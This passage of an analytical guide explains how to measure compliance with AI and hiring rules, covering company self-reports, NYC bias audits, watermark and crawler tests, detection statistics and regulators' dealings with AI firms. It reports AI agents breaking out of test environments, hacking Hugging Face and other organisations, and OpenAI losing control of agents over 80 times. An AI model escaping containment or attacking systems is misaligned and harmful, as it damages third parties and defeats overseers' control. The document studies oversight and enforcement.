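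About 85% of the companies gave the senator some information, but only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center, and fewer than half posted an update on the accord's site. A senator who chairs the intelligence committee evidently gets more replies than a nonprofit, so whether a company answers depends on who is asking as well as on what it has to hide.

The Brennan Center rated each company's promises to protect elections from AI as met, partly met, or not met, and combined the last category with "no information provided". *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which describes the method, explains that the center took the companies' claims as true and did not check them. None of the "not met" ratings was a finding that a company had broken a promise, because 65.5% were given when a company sent no report and the rest when a report skipped the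 promise.

The published scores depend heavily on what a company writes about its conduct, and in the following three cases they differed even though the conduct was the same. Adobe did not answer the Brennan Center and so received "not met" on all eight promises in that round, but its best ratings across the three rounds show four promises met and three partly met. Amazon received "met" for detecting deceptive content based on its reply to Warner, and "not met" based on its email to the center, which did not mention detection. Google received "partially met" for public education in one report, and "met" in another that included figures such as a €25 million contribution to media literacy.

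The center also published the emails, in which it had asked for "specific actions" under each numbered commitment. Amazon (2025) replied 12 days after the deadline with a general account of its AI safety work. Arm, a chip designer, sent one paragraph. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, answered within three hours and pointed to an earlier public post. Google, asked about two sets of promises, went through the White House commitments one by one, but for the elections accord it only referred the center to its existing update. The center's request gave the deadline as "Monday, January 16th", but the 16th was a Thursday, and Arm had to write back to ask which day was meant.

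A company's silence is weak evidence even when the question is clear. Suppose 55% of companies that kept a promise would reply to a nonprofit's question about it, and 35% of those that broke it would. If an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a company kept its promise, silence lowers that estimate only to about 41%. The Future of Life Institute's survey offers slightly better evidence because it has asked repeatedly. xAI did not respond in 2026, for the first time since the index began, and a change in a company's habits is stronger evidence than silence from a company that never replies.

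Companies' replies are most useful when later evidence could contradict them. A broad question such as "How are you meeting your commitments?" lets a company simply list the good things it has done. When Midas asked Google about the Deep Think evaluations, Google replied that the product ran on Gemini 3 Pro, a claim that a former employee or a later document could confirm or refute. Under SB 53's ban on false statements, an untrue answer about compliance could also be penalized. An analyst should therefore ask every company the same narrow question, such as "On what date did you finish the evaluations for this model, and on what date did staff first use it?", and save the full reply with its date.

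## Testing behaviour from outside

A company's answer to a letter is hard to verify, but some rules affect things that anyone can inspect, such as a page on an employer's website or a hidden mark in an image. Researchers have directly tested conduct covered by New York City's hiring law, the EU's duty to mark AI-generated content, and website owners' instructions to AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. These tests are usually better evidence than scores based on company documents, but they can miss violations, and a search that finds nothing may mean only that the rule did not apply.

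### What 391 employers posted under New York's hiring law

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement of Local Law 144 began, *Null Compliance* (2024) counted how many employers had posted the bias audits and candidate notices that the law requires. The researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and the job site Indeed. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers checked what the students submitted, discarded unrelated documents, and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

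| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Of the 391 employers, 18 (4.6%) posted audit reports, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 7%. Only 11 posted both documents.

That interval accounts only for random sampling error. The researchers sampled from a list that combined employers that had hired Cornell graduates, leading internship providers, and employers from a pilot study. The pilot had searched for published audit reports, so including the employers it found probably raised the rate. The list also leans towards professional jobs, so the result may not hold for restaurants or warehouses.

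The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. It covers hiring software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Each employer judges whether its software is covered, so two employers could use the same product and only one of them would have to publish an audit. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, a problem the study calls "null compliance". It gives seven possible reasons for finding no audit.

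| Why a search found nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such software | No |
| It uses the software but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the software is covered |
| It decided that its software is not covered | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the software meanwhile |
| It had an audit and kept the result private | Yes |
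| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents where few people would look | Perhaps not |

Of the 391 employers, 18 published audit reports. The compliance rate is unknown because it depends on how many of the 391 use software that the law covers. If all of them do, 4.6% complied. If a fifth do, or about 78 employers, the rate is 23%, and if only a twentieth do, or about 20, it is 92%. Some employers may also publish when they don't have to. One posted an audit with a disclaimer saying that its tool fell outside the law.

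Employers' replies did not settle whether they were complying. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two sent audit reports that the search had missed. One said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York City. This is a legal way to avoid the law's requirements, and some of the law's drafters may have hoped for it. An analyst should code a missing report as "unknown" unless other evidence, such as a job advertisement that mentions automated scoring, suggests that the employer uses covered software.

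Employers may also have posted mainly the favourable reports. Each report compares how often the software selects people from different groups. US regulators treat it as a warning sign when a group's selection rate is less than 0.8 times that of the most successful group, and only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began searching.

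Employers have a financial reason not to publish. The fine for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year, while a published report with bad ratios could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

### The same 32 companies, checked twice

The city's count of violations was also a poor guide to compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

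DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. These employers are the most likely to be ignoring the law.

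If all 17 instances were real violations, the agency had noticed about 6% of them. If ten employers in a new sample were breaking the law and the agency had a 6% chance of noticing each violation, it would miss all ten more than half the time. Its report of zero violations would then be almost no evidence of compliance.

The 6% figure is rough. The auditors called the instances "potential" violations, perhaps because they also could not always tell whether the law applied, and one company may account for several. Even if only half of the 17 were actual violations, the agency would have caught fewer than one in eight.

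The agency has committed to most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. As with US bank orders after 1989, a rise in its count of violations may therefore mean that it is searching harder, not that conduct has worsened.

### Do image generators mark their output?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can read. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for systems already on the market (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The maximum fine is the same as for providers of general-purpose models.

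A test run before the duty applied provides a baseline. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two images with each, one from the harmless prompt "A PhD student" and one from a prompt for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They checked the images for a label in the file's metadata (the descriptive text stored alongside the picture), an invisible watermark in the pixels, and a digital fingerprint that software can match against a record. They also read the providers' documentation and, where they could, the code.

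Nineteen of the 50 systems used some kind of machine-readable mark, but five of those marked only some of their images. Eight of the ten systems from companies that ran their own models marked their output, compared with 11 of the 40 that relied on other companies' models or were hosted on Hugging Face. Only nine systems added visible labels, and five of these let users remove them, for example by paying.

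Company statements unexpectedly understated the use of invisible watermarks. Companies did not disclose the watermarks in six of the eight systems that had them. The researchers found these watermarks only by running a detection program.

On 21 September 2026, after the duty began, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular generators (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable signals. The other two, both from the video and image generator Luma, had only a visible watermark.

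Marking rates were 38% in the 2025 test and 88% in the 2026 test, after the law applied, but the figures are not directly comparable because the samples differ. The 2025 test included many small apps, while the 2026 test covered ten well-known tools. The most similar group in the 2025 sample is companies with their own models, and 80% of them already marked their images. The five providers in both studies (OpenAI, Google, Adobe, Runway and xAI) were all marking images in 2025. The later test provides almost no evidence about small apps, where most of the unmarked images came from.

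The 17 files are also closer to ten independent tests than 17, because a generator that marks one image will usually mark the next. Luma was not necessarily breaking the law, because a system already on the market in August had until December to comply. To test compliance now, an analyst would have to generate new files after 2 December, preferably with the small apps that did badly in 2025.

An analyst also needs to get the files directly from the generator. When the researchers uploaded theirs to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and downloaded them again, most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own tools could still detect. Someone who collected AI images from social media and found no marks could therefore wrongly blame the company whose generator made them. The platforms' labels are a poor substitute, since they appeared on only 36 of 59 uploads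 even though most of the files had carried signals.

The companies' detection tools have problems too. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a test of 13 companies that the publication ran in August 2026 with WITNESS, a human rights group. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a tool that recognised all the images its own generator had made.

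A missing detector is better evidence of a violation than a missing mark, because the public has to be able to find a tool meant for them. California's AI Transparency Act already required a detector from providers with at least a million users, but in the EU only the signatories of a voluntary code had agreed to build one.

### Text that outsiders cannot test

Watermarks in text are much harder to check than marks in images. Anthropic states in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 will embed watermarks in the text they generate. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains the method. When a model has several acceptable next words, a secret key determines which of them the system slightly favours. Someone who holds the key can count how often the favoured words appear and judge whether the model wrote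 the passage. An outsider without the key or a detector cannot tell marked text from unmarked text by reading it.

Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version of the technique on two models that anyone can download. They found no measurable loss of quality in prose beyond random variation. In code, detection was close to chance because code leaves the model little choice of words. The settings Anthropic uses for Claude are not public, so results for Claude may differ.

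Anthropic says it adds no hidden characters to Claude's output. Users can check this by inspecting the text, and those who have done so character by character have so far found nothing to contradict the claim.

Anthropic has promised a public interface for detection. On the day the last EU deadline passed, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reported that large technology companies were still struggling to let people check whether text had come from their tools. Until a company releases a working detector, the right code for its text marking is "unknown", even if its public statements are detailed and plausible.

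### Do AI crawlers obey robots.txt?

A website owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. The file cannot block crawlers, and *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stronger system, describes it as a preference signal used as a licensing system. Owners still use it heavily. Between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers grew from almost nothing to cover more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites in several large training collections.

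The EU has given robots.txt some legal weight. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose models agree to follow the file and to publish information that lets rightsholders learn which crawlers they use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). A company whose crawler ignores robots.txt may therefore be breaking a commitment if it has signed, but only a convention if it hasn't.

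Testing whether crawlers obey a site's rules is easy, because the site's server records every request. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) set up two websites that banned AI crawlers in different ways. One site's file told all crawlers to stay out, and the other's listed AI crawlers by name. This can separate crawlers that ignore only a general ban from those that also ignore a ban that names them. The researchers recorded which crawlers visited from September 2024 to March 2025. In November 2024 they also asked AI assistants to visit the sites, which tested 23 third-party assistant crawlers as well as those built into products such as ChatGPT.

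Server logs are useful for catching crawlers that identify themselves but disobey a ban. If a crawler reads the ban and then downloads the banned pages, the log shows both requests. But any program can use another crawler's name, so the researchers compared visitors' internet addresses with those that companies publish or other people had reported.

It is harder to show that a crawler obeys a ban than that it breaks one. If the crawler reads the ban and leaves, it has obeyed. If it never visits, it has not been tested, and if it poses as an ordinary web browser, it will look like a human visitor.

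Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, ran a larger test on their university's websites. Over 40 days, they tracked 130 bots that identified themselves while changing the instructions in the robots.txt file. The bots were less likely to follow strict instructions than mild ones. Some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file, so an average across all bots would be misleading.

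*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) notes that research on robots.txt mostly treats AI crawlers as one class or concentrates on those that collect training data. One company may run separate crawlers for training, for search and for fetching pages that users ask about, and it may argue that fetching a page for a user is not crawling. An analyst should test each crawler separately and give it its own code.

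### How much a clean test is worth

Suppose an analyst generates 60 images from randomly chosen prompts and finds a mark in every one. The generator may still leave some images unmarked. If the true rate of unmarked images is p, the chance of seeing none in n random tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the true violation rate is 5%, the chance that 60 tests find no violations is about 4.6%. By convention, statisticians rule out rates that would make the result less than 5% likely, so 60 tests without a violation rule out rates above about 5%, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the approximate limit, so ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 tests without a violation.

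This assumes the check catches every violation. If it catches only a share s of them, the analyst has to divide the limit by s.

| Random tests, no violation found | Highest plausible rate if the check catches all violations | If it catches 60% | If it catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 23% | 70% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% | 24% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.7% | 5% |

New York City's check caught perhaps 6% of the problems. With a check that weak, 60 clean results would be compatible with a violation rate of about 80%. Improving the check often helps more than adding tests. Raising the share of violations caught from 20% to 60% helps as much as tripling the sample.

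When a test does find violations, the correction must also allow for false alarms:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of violations caught − false alarm rate).

If a check flags 10% of products, catches 60% of real violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant products, the true violation rate is (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05), or about 9%. False alarms matter most when violations are rare. If the true rate were 1%, the same check would flag about 5.6% of products, and nearly nine in ten of those would be compliant.

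The analyst can measure these error rates by testing the check on cases with known answers. For image marks, the analyst can run the detector on files known to carry a mark and on copies with the mark removed. For a search of company websites, the analyst can include a few companies whose documents they have already located and see whether the searchers find them. The students in New York did a good search but still missed at least two audit reports.

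The formulas also depend on the tests being random and independent. Sixty images from one prompt show only how the generator handles that prompt. A generator might mark images made on its website but not those requested by other companies' software, and tests on the website would miss this. A company may also behave differently when it recognises a tester. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and kept emissions low only during them. AI companies can identify testers by the account used, for instance, so an analyst should use ordinary accounts and vary the time, place and wording of the tests.

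### Checking company reports against an independent measure

Many rules require a company to measure itself or hire someone to do it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied the second arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to have their pollution audited by private firms that they chose and paid. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent teams measuring the same pollution found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

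The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers changed the auditing rules for about half of them. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, sent other teams to repeat some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a violating plant as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution. Because the researchers made most of the changes together, they couldn't measure exactly how much each contributed, but the results are strong evidence that auditors' reports depend on who selects and pays them.

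Employers under Local Law 144 also choose and pay their auditors. This makes the low number of bad ratios in the New York reports harder to trust, though nobody has repeated those audits independently. The same caution applies when an AI company hires an outside firm to test a model and then summarises the result in its own model card.

Behaviour can be measured independently without a visit. In July 2014 China tightened the limits on sulphur dioxide from existing coal power plants. The limit was 50 milligrams per cubic metre in designated "key" regions and generally 200 elsewhere. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared readings from monitors on the plants' chimneys with NASA satellite measurements of sulphur dioxide in the air above. The two sources broadly agreed outside the key regions, but in the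 key regions the monitors showed large reductions that the satellite data did not confirm.

The mismatch does not prove that any particular plant falsified its readings, because a satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide over an area, including pollution from other sources. But the satellite and plant readings diverged where the rule was hardest to meet, and plants had the strongest reason to misreport there. An analyst with time for only a few independent checks should therefore use them on the duties that are most expensive to meet, and on results that fall just inside a limit.

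### Estimating the violations that nobody found

Sometimes an analyst has only a list of known violations and no independent measure of conduct. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) offers a way to estimate how many violations stay hidden. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the fraud at its client Enron. Its other clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny from those auditors, investors and the press. If these companies had been no more prone to fraud than others, any extra fraud found among them must reflect the closer scrutiny.

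Suppose, for illustration, that the closer search exposes fraud at 9% of the former Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposes it at 3% of similar companies. Since even the closer search will miss some cases, ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of the fraud (3 ÷ 9).

Dyck and colleagues estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. On that basis, they estimated that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a 95% interval of 7% to 14%. Both estimates depend on the assumption that clients of the auditor Arthur Andersen were typical. If Andersen was lax and attracted or encouraged dishonest companies, the method would overstate the share of fraud that goes undetected.

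The New York audit allows the same calculation with a cleaner comparison, because the weak and strong searches covered the same 32 companies, but that is a small sample. AI developers offer even fewer cases, but the reasoning still helps when a lawsuit, a leak or a hack exposes one company's internal records. The analyst can list the violations that emerge and count how many of them outsiders already knew about. This works best if the exposure had nothing to do with the rule in question, since a company sued over a suspected violation is not typical.

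Two searchers can also estimate how many violations they both missed. Suppose one finds ten, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second searcher found four of the first one's ten, or 40%, which suggests that the second searcher's eight are about 40% of the total. The total would then be about 20. The two have found 14 between them, so about six would remain. The estimate will be too low if some violations, such as a secret bias audit or an undeclared crawler, are hidden from both.

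## Finding traces of confidential contact between regulators and AI companies

A regulator may know about violations that outsiders have missed, and may have raised them with the company in private. Such contact often leaves a trace. Officials mention it in interviews, lawyers describe it in lawsuits, and products sometimes disappear from one region with little explanation. Evidence of contact helps show whether a company obeyed a rule because of pressure or would have done the same anyway. It doesn't prove that the company obeyed, because regulators also contact companies that ignore them.

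| Trace | What it can reveal | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Court filing | Subpoenas, earlier correspondence, what the company admitted | Good on the existence of contact, one-sided on the rest |
| Official's briefing or interview | That talks took place, and roughly why | Good on existence, selective on content |
| Company's own statement | An inquiry that the regulator has not announced | Good when the news hurts the company |
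| Sudden product change | That something made the company act | Weak alone, better if the change affects only one jurisdiction |
| Securities filing | Investigations big enough to matter to investors | Good on what it contains, but an omission means little |
| Freedom-of-information release | Dates, names and subject lines | Authentic, but late and often redacted |
| Budget and staffing | How much private enforcement an agency could manage | Sets only an upper limit |
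| Whistleblower | Instructions that staff received, facts the company withheld | Depends on what the person was able to see |

### The EU's requests to AI developers

Before 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office could talk to developers of general-purpose AI models but could not penalise them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) describes the Office's approach in that period as "very cooperative". Mätzler is a partner at Prighter, a firm that represents these developers before the EU authorities, and so has first-hand knowledge but also a reason to present the period since then as something companies need help with.

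The best public view of this cooperative phase came on 31 July, when a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents to Brussels "bilaterally before they become public", according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. OpenAI had announced ten days earlier that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The official did not rule out more formal steps. The statement is strong evidence of contact, since either company could have contradicted it, but it doesn't show that the Commission was satisfied with what it heard.

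The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Outsiders learned of them two days later from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) describes two sets of questions. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, so that figure is not a count of the companies asked about safety.

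Virkkunen did not name the companies that received questions but explained how they were chosen. Some providers did not get the safety questions because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them for months. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had heard from the Commission, and none replied immediately.

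Each request was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine for a misleading answer, while a request made by formal decision obliges it to reply. The AI Office seems to have borrowed this distinction. Euractiv reports that if a company does not respond, the Commission can send a second request, and that the company risks a fine for silence only after that.

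In October the Commission's dealings with two companies became public. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported by 9 October, in *KI-Angriffe* (2026), that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks by their AI systems. On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) added more detail, including the reason for the requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the AI Office had judged the documents that the companies handed over voluntarily to be insufficient.

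The Commission more likely sent these two requests in October than in August, though the timing is uncertain. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates them to October. It cites Bloomberg's sources, who said the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Those questions differ from August's. However, Virkkunen, speaking at a summit in Dublin, described requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", the same topics as in August, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among the unnamed recipients that month. If the requests were sent in October, both companies may have avoided a formal request in August because they were already talking to the Commission, and received one in October because the talks had not produced enough.

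By 4 December, Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Euronews had described the EU as "investigating" the two companies since October, as had other outlets. An analyst should record the confirmed step as a request for information and use "investigation" only for formal proceedings.

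News coverage also makes the evidence look broader than it is, because three of the five articles draw on the other two. Bot Mutiny's article and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) both draw on the Euronews report. Nemko Digital, which sells compliance services, summarises the Euractiv interview in *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

### What a formal request implies about cooperation

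According to Virkkunen's account of the August round, companies that ignored informal questions received formal ones. This partly supports outsiders who take a formal request as a sign that a company is in trouble, and the absence of one as a sign that it is not. But a company without a formal request may have had more contact with the regulator than a company with one.

How much an analyst can learn from a request depends on why the regulator sent it. Suppose the analyst thinks a company is equally likely to be cooperating closely with the AI Office or ignoring its informal questions. For illustration, assume that in a routine round like August's, the chance of receiving a request is 0.20 for a cooperative company and 0.90 for an unresponsive one. If the company receives a request, the probability that it is unresponsive is then 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.20), or about 82%.

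After a public incident, the regulator needs answers on the record from everyone involved, so the chance of a formal request might be 0.70 for a cooperative company and 0.95 for an unresponsive one. If the two kinds of company were equally likely beforehand, the probability that a recipient is unresponsive is only about 58%. The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which followed public incidents, suggest that the companies' voluntary disclosures fell short, but they are weak evidence that the two were less cooperative than developers that had no incident.

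The Commission also has reasons to send a formal written request even to a company that cooperates fully. The request restarts the time limit on fines, and it can give the company a legal basis for handing over documents it had promised customers or contractors to keep confidential.

The absence of a request is harder to use as evidence. If the analyst knew for certain that a company had received none in a routine round, the probability that it was cooperating in close contact with the AI Office would rise from 50% to about 89%. This inference is weaker for smaller companies, because the AI Office may never have looked at them. If all three possibilities start out equally likely, the probabilities become 42% for close contact, 5% for ignored questions and 53% for no contact. The AI Office is very unlikely to have overlooked a company as prominent as Google.

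The Commission keeps the names of companies that receive requests confidential, so an analyst can observe only that no report names a particular company. If one recipient in ten becomes known, the absence of a report raises the probability of cooperation from 50% to about 52%, a much smaller increase than if the analyst had the list of recipients.

A formal request doesn't imply a violation either, and in this case the law may not apply. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubted in October that the act reaches that far. If the Commission drops the matter without giving its reasons, the analyst should not count that as a finding of compliance, because the companies may have behaved well or the act may not have covered what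 they did.

### California's investigation of OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has been more open than the Commission, though not consistently. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reports that in January 2025 his office asked OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of its nonprofit, and described the question as part of an ongoing investigation. That September, Bonta told a reporter that he had recently spoken privately with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about children's use of chatbots. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Bonta found the company responsive. Outsiders might never have learned of the conversation if the reporter had not asked.

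In February 2026, the same office refused to confirm or deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. It had confirmed an inquiry a year earlier, so it had no fixed practice of refusing.

The California attorney general's involvement in the Hugging Face case became public only several weeks after the July breach, when Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. Shopifreaks adds that Bonta had cleared OpenAI's restructuring the year before, on the basis of a binding agreement that obliged the company to keep an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. California therefore had a private source of leverage over OpenAI that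 did not depend on SB 53.

At the end of September, the California Attorney General's office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, and announced it almost immediately. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the office added that it was monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California laws. That statement is too general to show the scale of the monitoring, which could involve anything from a team of investigators to one lawyer following the news.

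Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The investigation and a subpoena were already public, so the complaint's main new information was about how the company had answered. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) refers to several subpoenas and alleges that OpenAI answered them with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and reports that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

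OpenAI probably reported at least 80 events of some kind, since a company has little reason to exaggerate such a figure to an office that is investigating it. But the complaint's introduction gives the state's paraphrase, without OpenAI's definition of losing control, so the events could range from an agent opening a forbidden web page to the hacking of another company. The state also makes all its factual allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for claims it expects to prove later.

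A second lawsuit shows how much the definition matters. In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the SpaceX companies that run Elon Musk's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in that suit, cites reports that AI companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of loss-of-control events. These numbers may be consistent with California's, since they cover several companies and perhaps milder events. The nonprofits could not subpoena anyone before suing, and they cite newspapers and broadcasters for individual incidents, so the complaint is not independent evidence of those incidents.

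OpenAI disputes the portrayal of it as secretive. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had released since the breach, and said it had engaged "constructively" with the Attorney General. His statement to the Associated Press did not address the figure of 80.

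Both accounts can be partly true, because OpenAI may have released a good deal about the Hugging Face breach but withheld details of the other incidents. The court could settle the matter if it has to rule on what the subpoenas required, because the judge would see the exchange itself.

The complaint's caption lists two legal grounds, California's unfair competition law and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Under public nuisance law, a court can order a defendant to stop endangering the public. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct.

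The suit could still rely on SB 53 under the first ground, because a plaintiff can treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles a breach of the SB 53 duty to follow a published framework, though an internal policy may be a different document. An analyst can settle whether the suit enforces SB 53 by checking each count of the complaint for that law, which begins at section 22757.10 of the Business and Professions Code.

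The state's choice to sue under older laws is weak evidence of whether OpenAI obeyed SB 53. The state may have found no breach, or it may have preferred nuisance law because a court can then order changes to how OpenAI tests its models, while SB 53 provides only for a modest fine. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release on the suit, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and testing models without adequate safeguards, which are broader charges than failing to follow one document.

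Court records can also expose weaknesses in an earlier private settlement. Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, argues that trial evidence suggests OpenAI withheld important facts while seeking Bonta's approval for its restructuring. The group opposed the outcome, so an analyst should check the trial exhibits rather than rely on its summary. If the group is right, a regulator's private approval shows only that the company passed a review of what it chose to submit.

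### Why some regulators publicise their demands

Other US states have handled OpenAI very differently from one another. Alabama put its demand online: the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) names the company, the official who received it and the consumer-protection law behind it. The accompanying release, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight". Pennsylvania announced that it had joined a coalition of states demanding answers. Both states publicized requests that the Commission would have kept confidential.

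Yet in June state attorneys general had kept a different OpenAI inquiry to themselves. The inquiry, into possible harm to users, became known through a leak to *The Wall Street Journal* and the company's confirmation. The Associated Press emailed a dozen attorneys general about it and had received no response when Fortune (2026) published its report. OpenAI, however, said it took the concerns seriously and intended to cooperate, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* (2026). An analyst who checked only the regulators' websites would have missed the inquiry.

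Most state attorneys general are elected, so they gain more from announcing action on an event voters have already heard about than from announcing a slow inquiry with an uncertain outcome. The inquiries they publicise will therefore tend to concern famous incidents, much as US bank regulators relied more on public information once their orders became public. If a state announces nothing, that is mild evidence that it has not opened a case when the incident was widely reported, but almost no evidence when only insiders know about the breach.

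Announcements can also be inaccurate. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) says OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July. By California's account, the agents were meant to stay inside OpenAI's research environment. The difference matters because both SB 53 and the AI Act treat a model on the market differently from one still in testing. An analyst can rely on such an announcement as evidence that a regulator made a demand, but should take the details of the incident from technical reports.

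### Federal pressure that shows up in products

The US federal government has left fewer documents but more visible effects. On 12 June 2026 it directed Anthropic to cut off access to two models for users abroad, citing national security, as Fortune reported the next day. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare also reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

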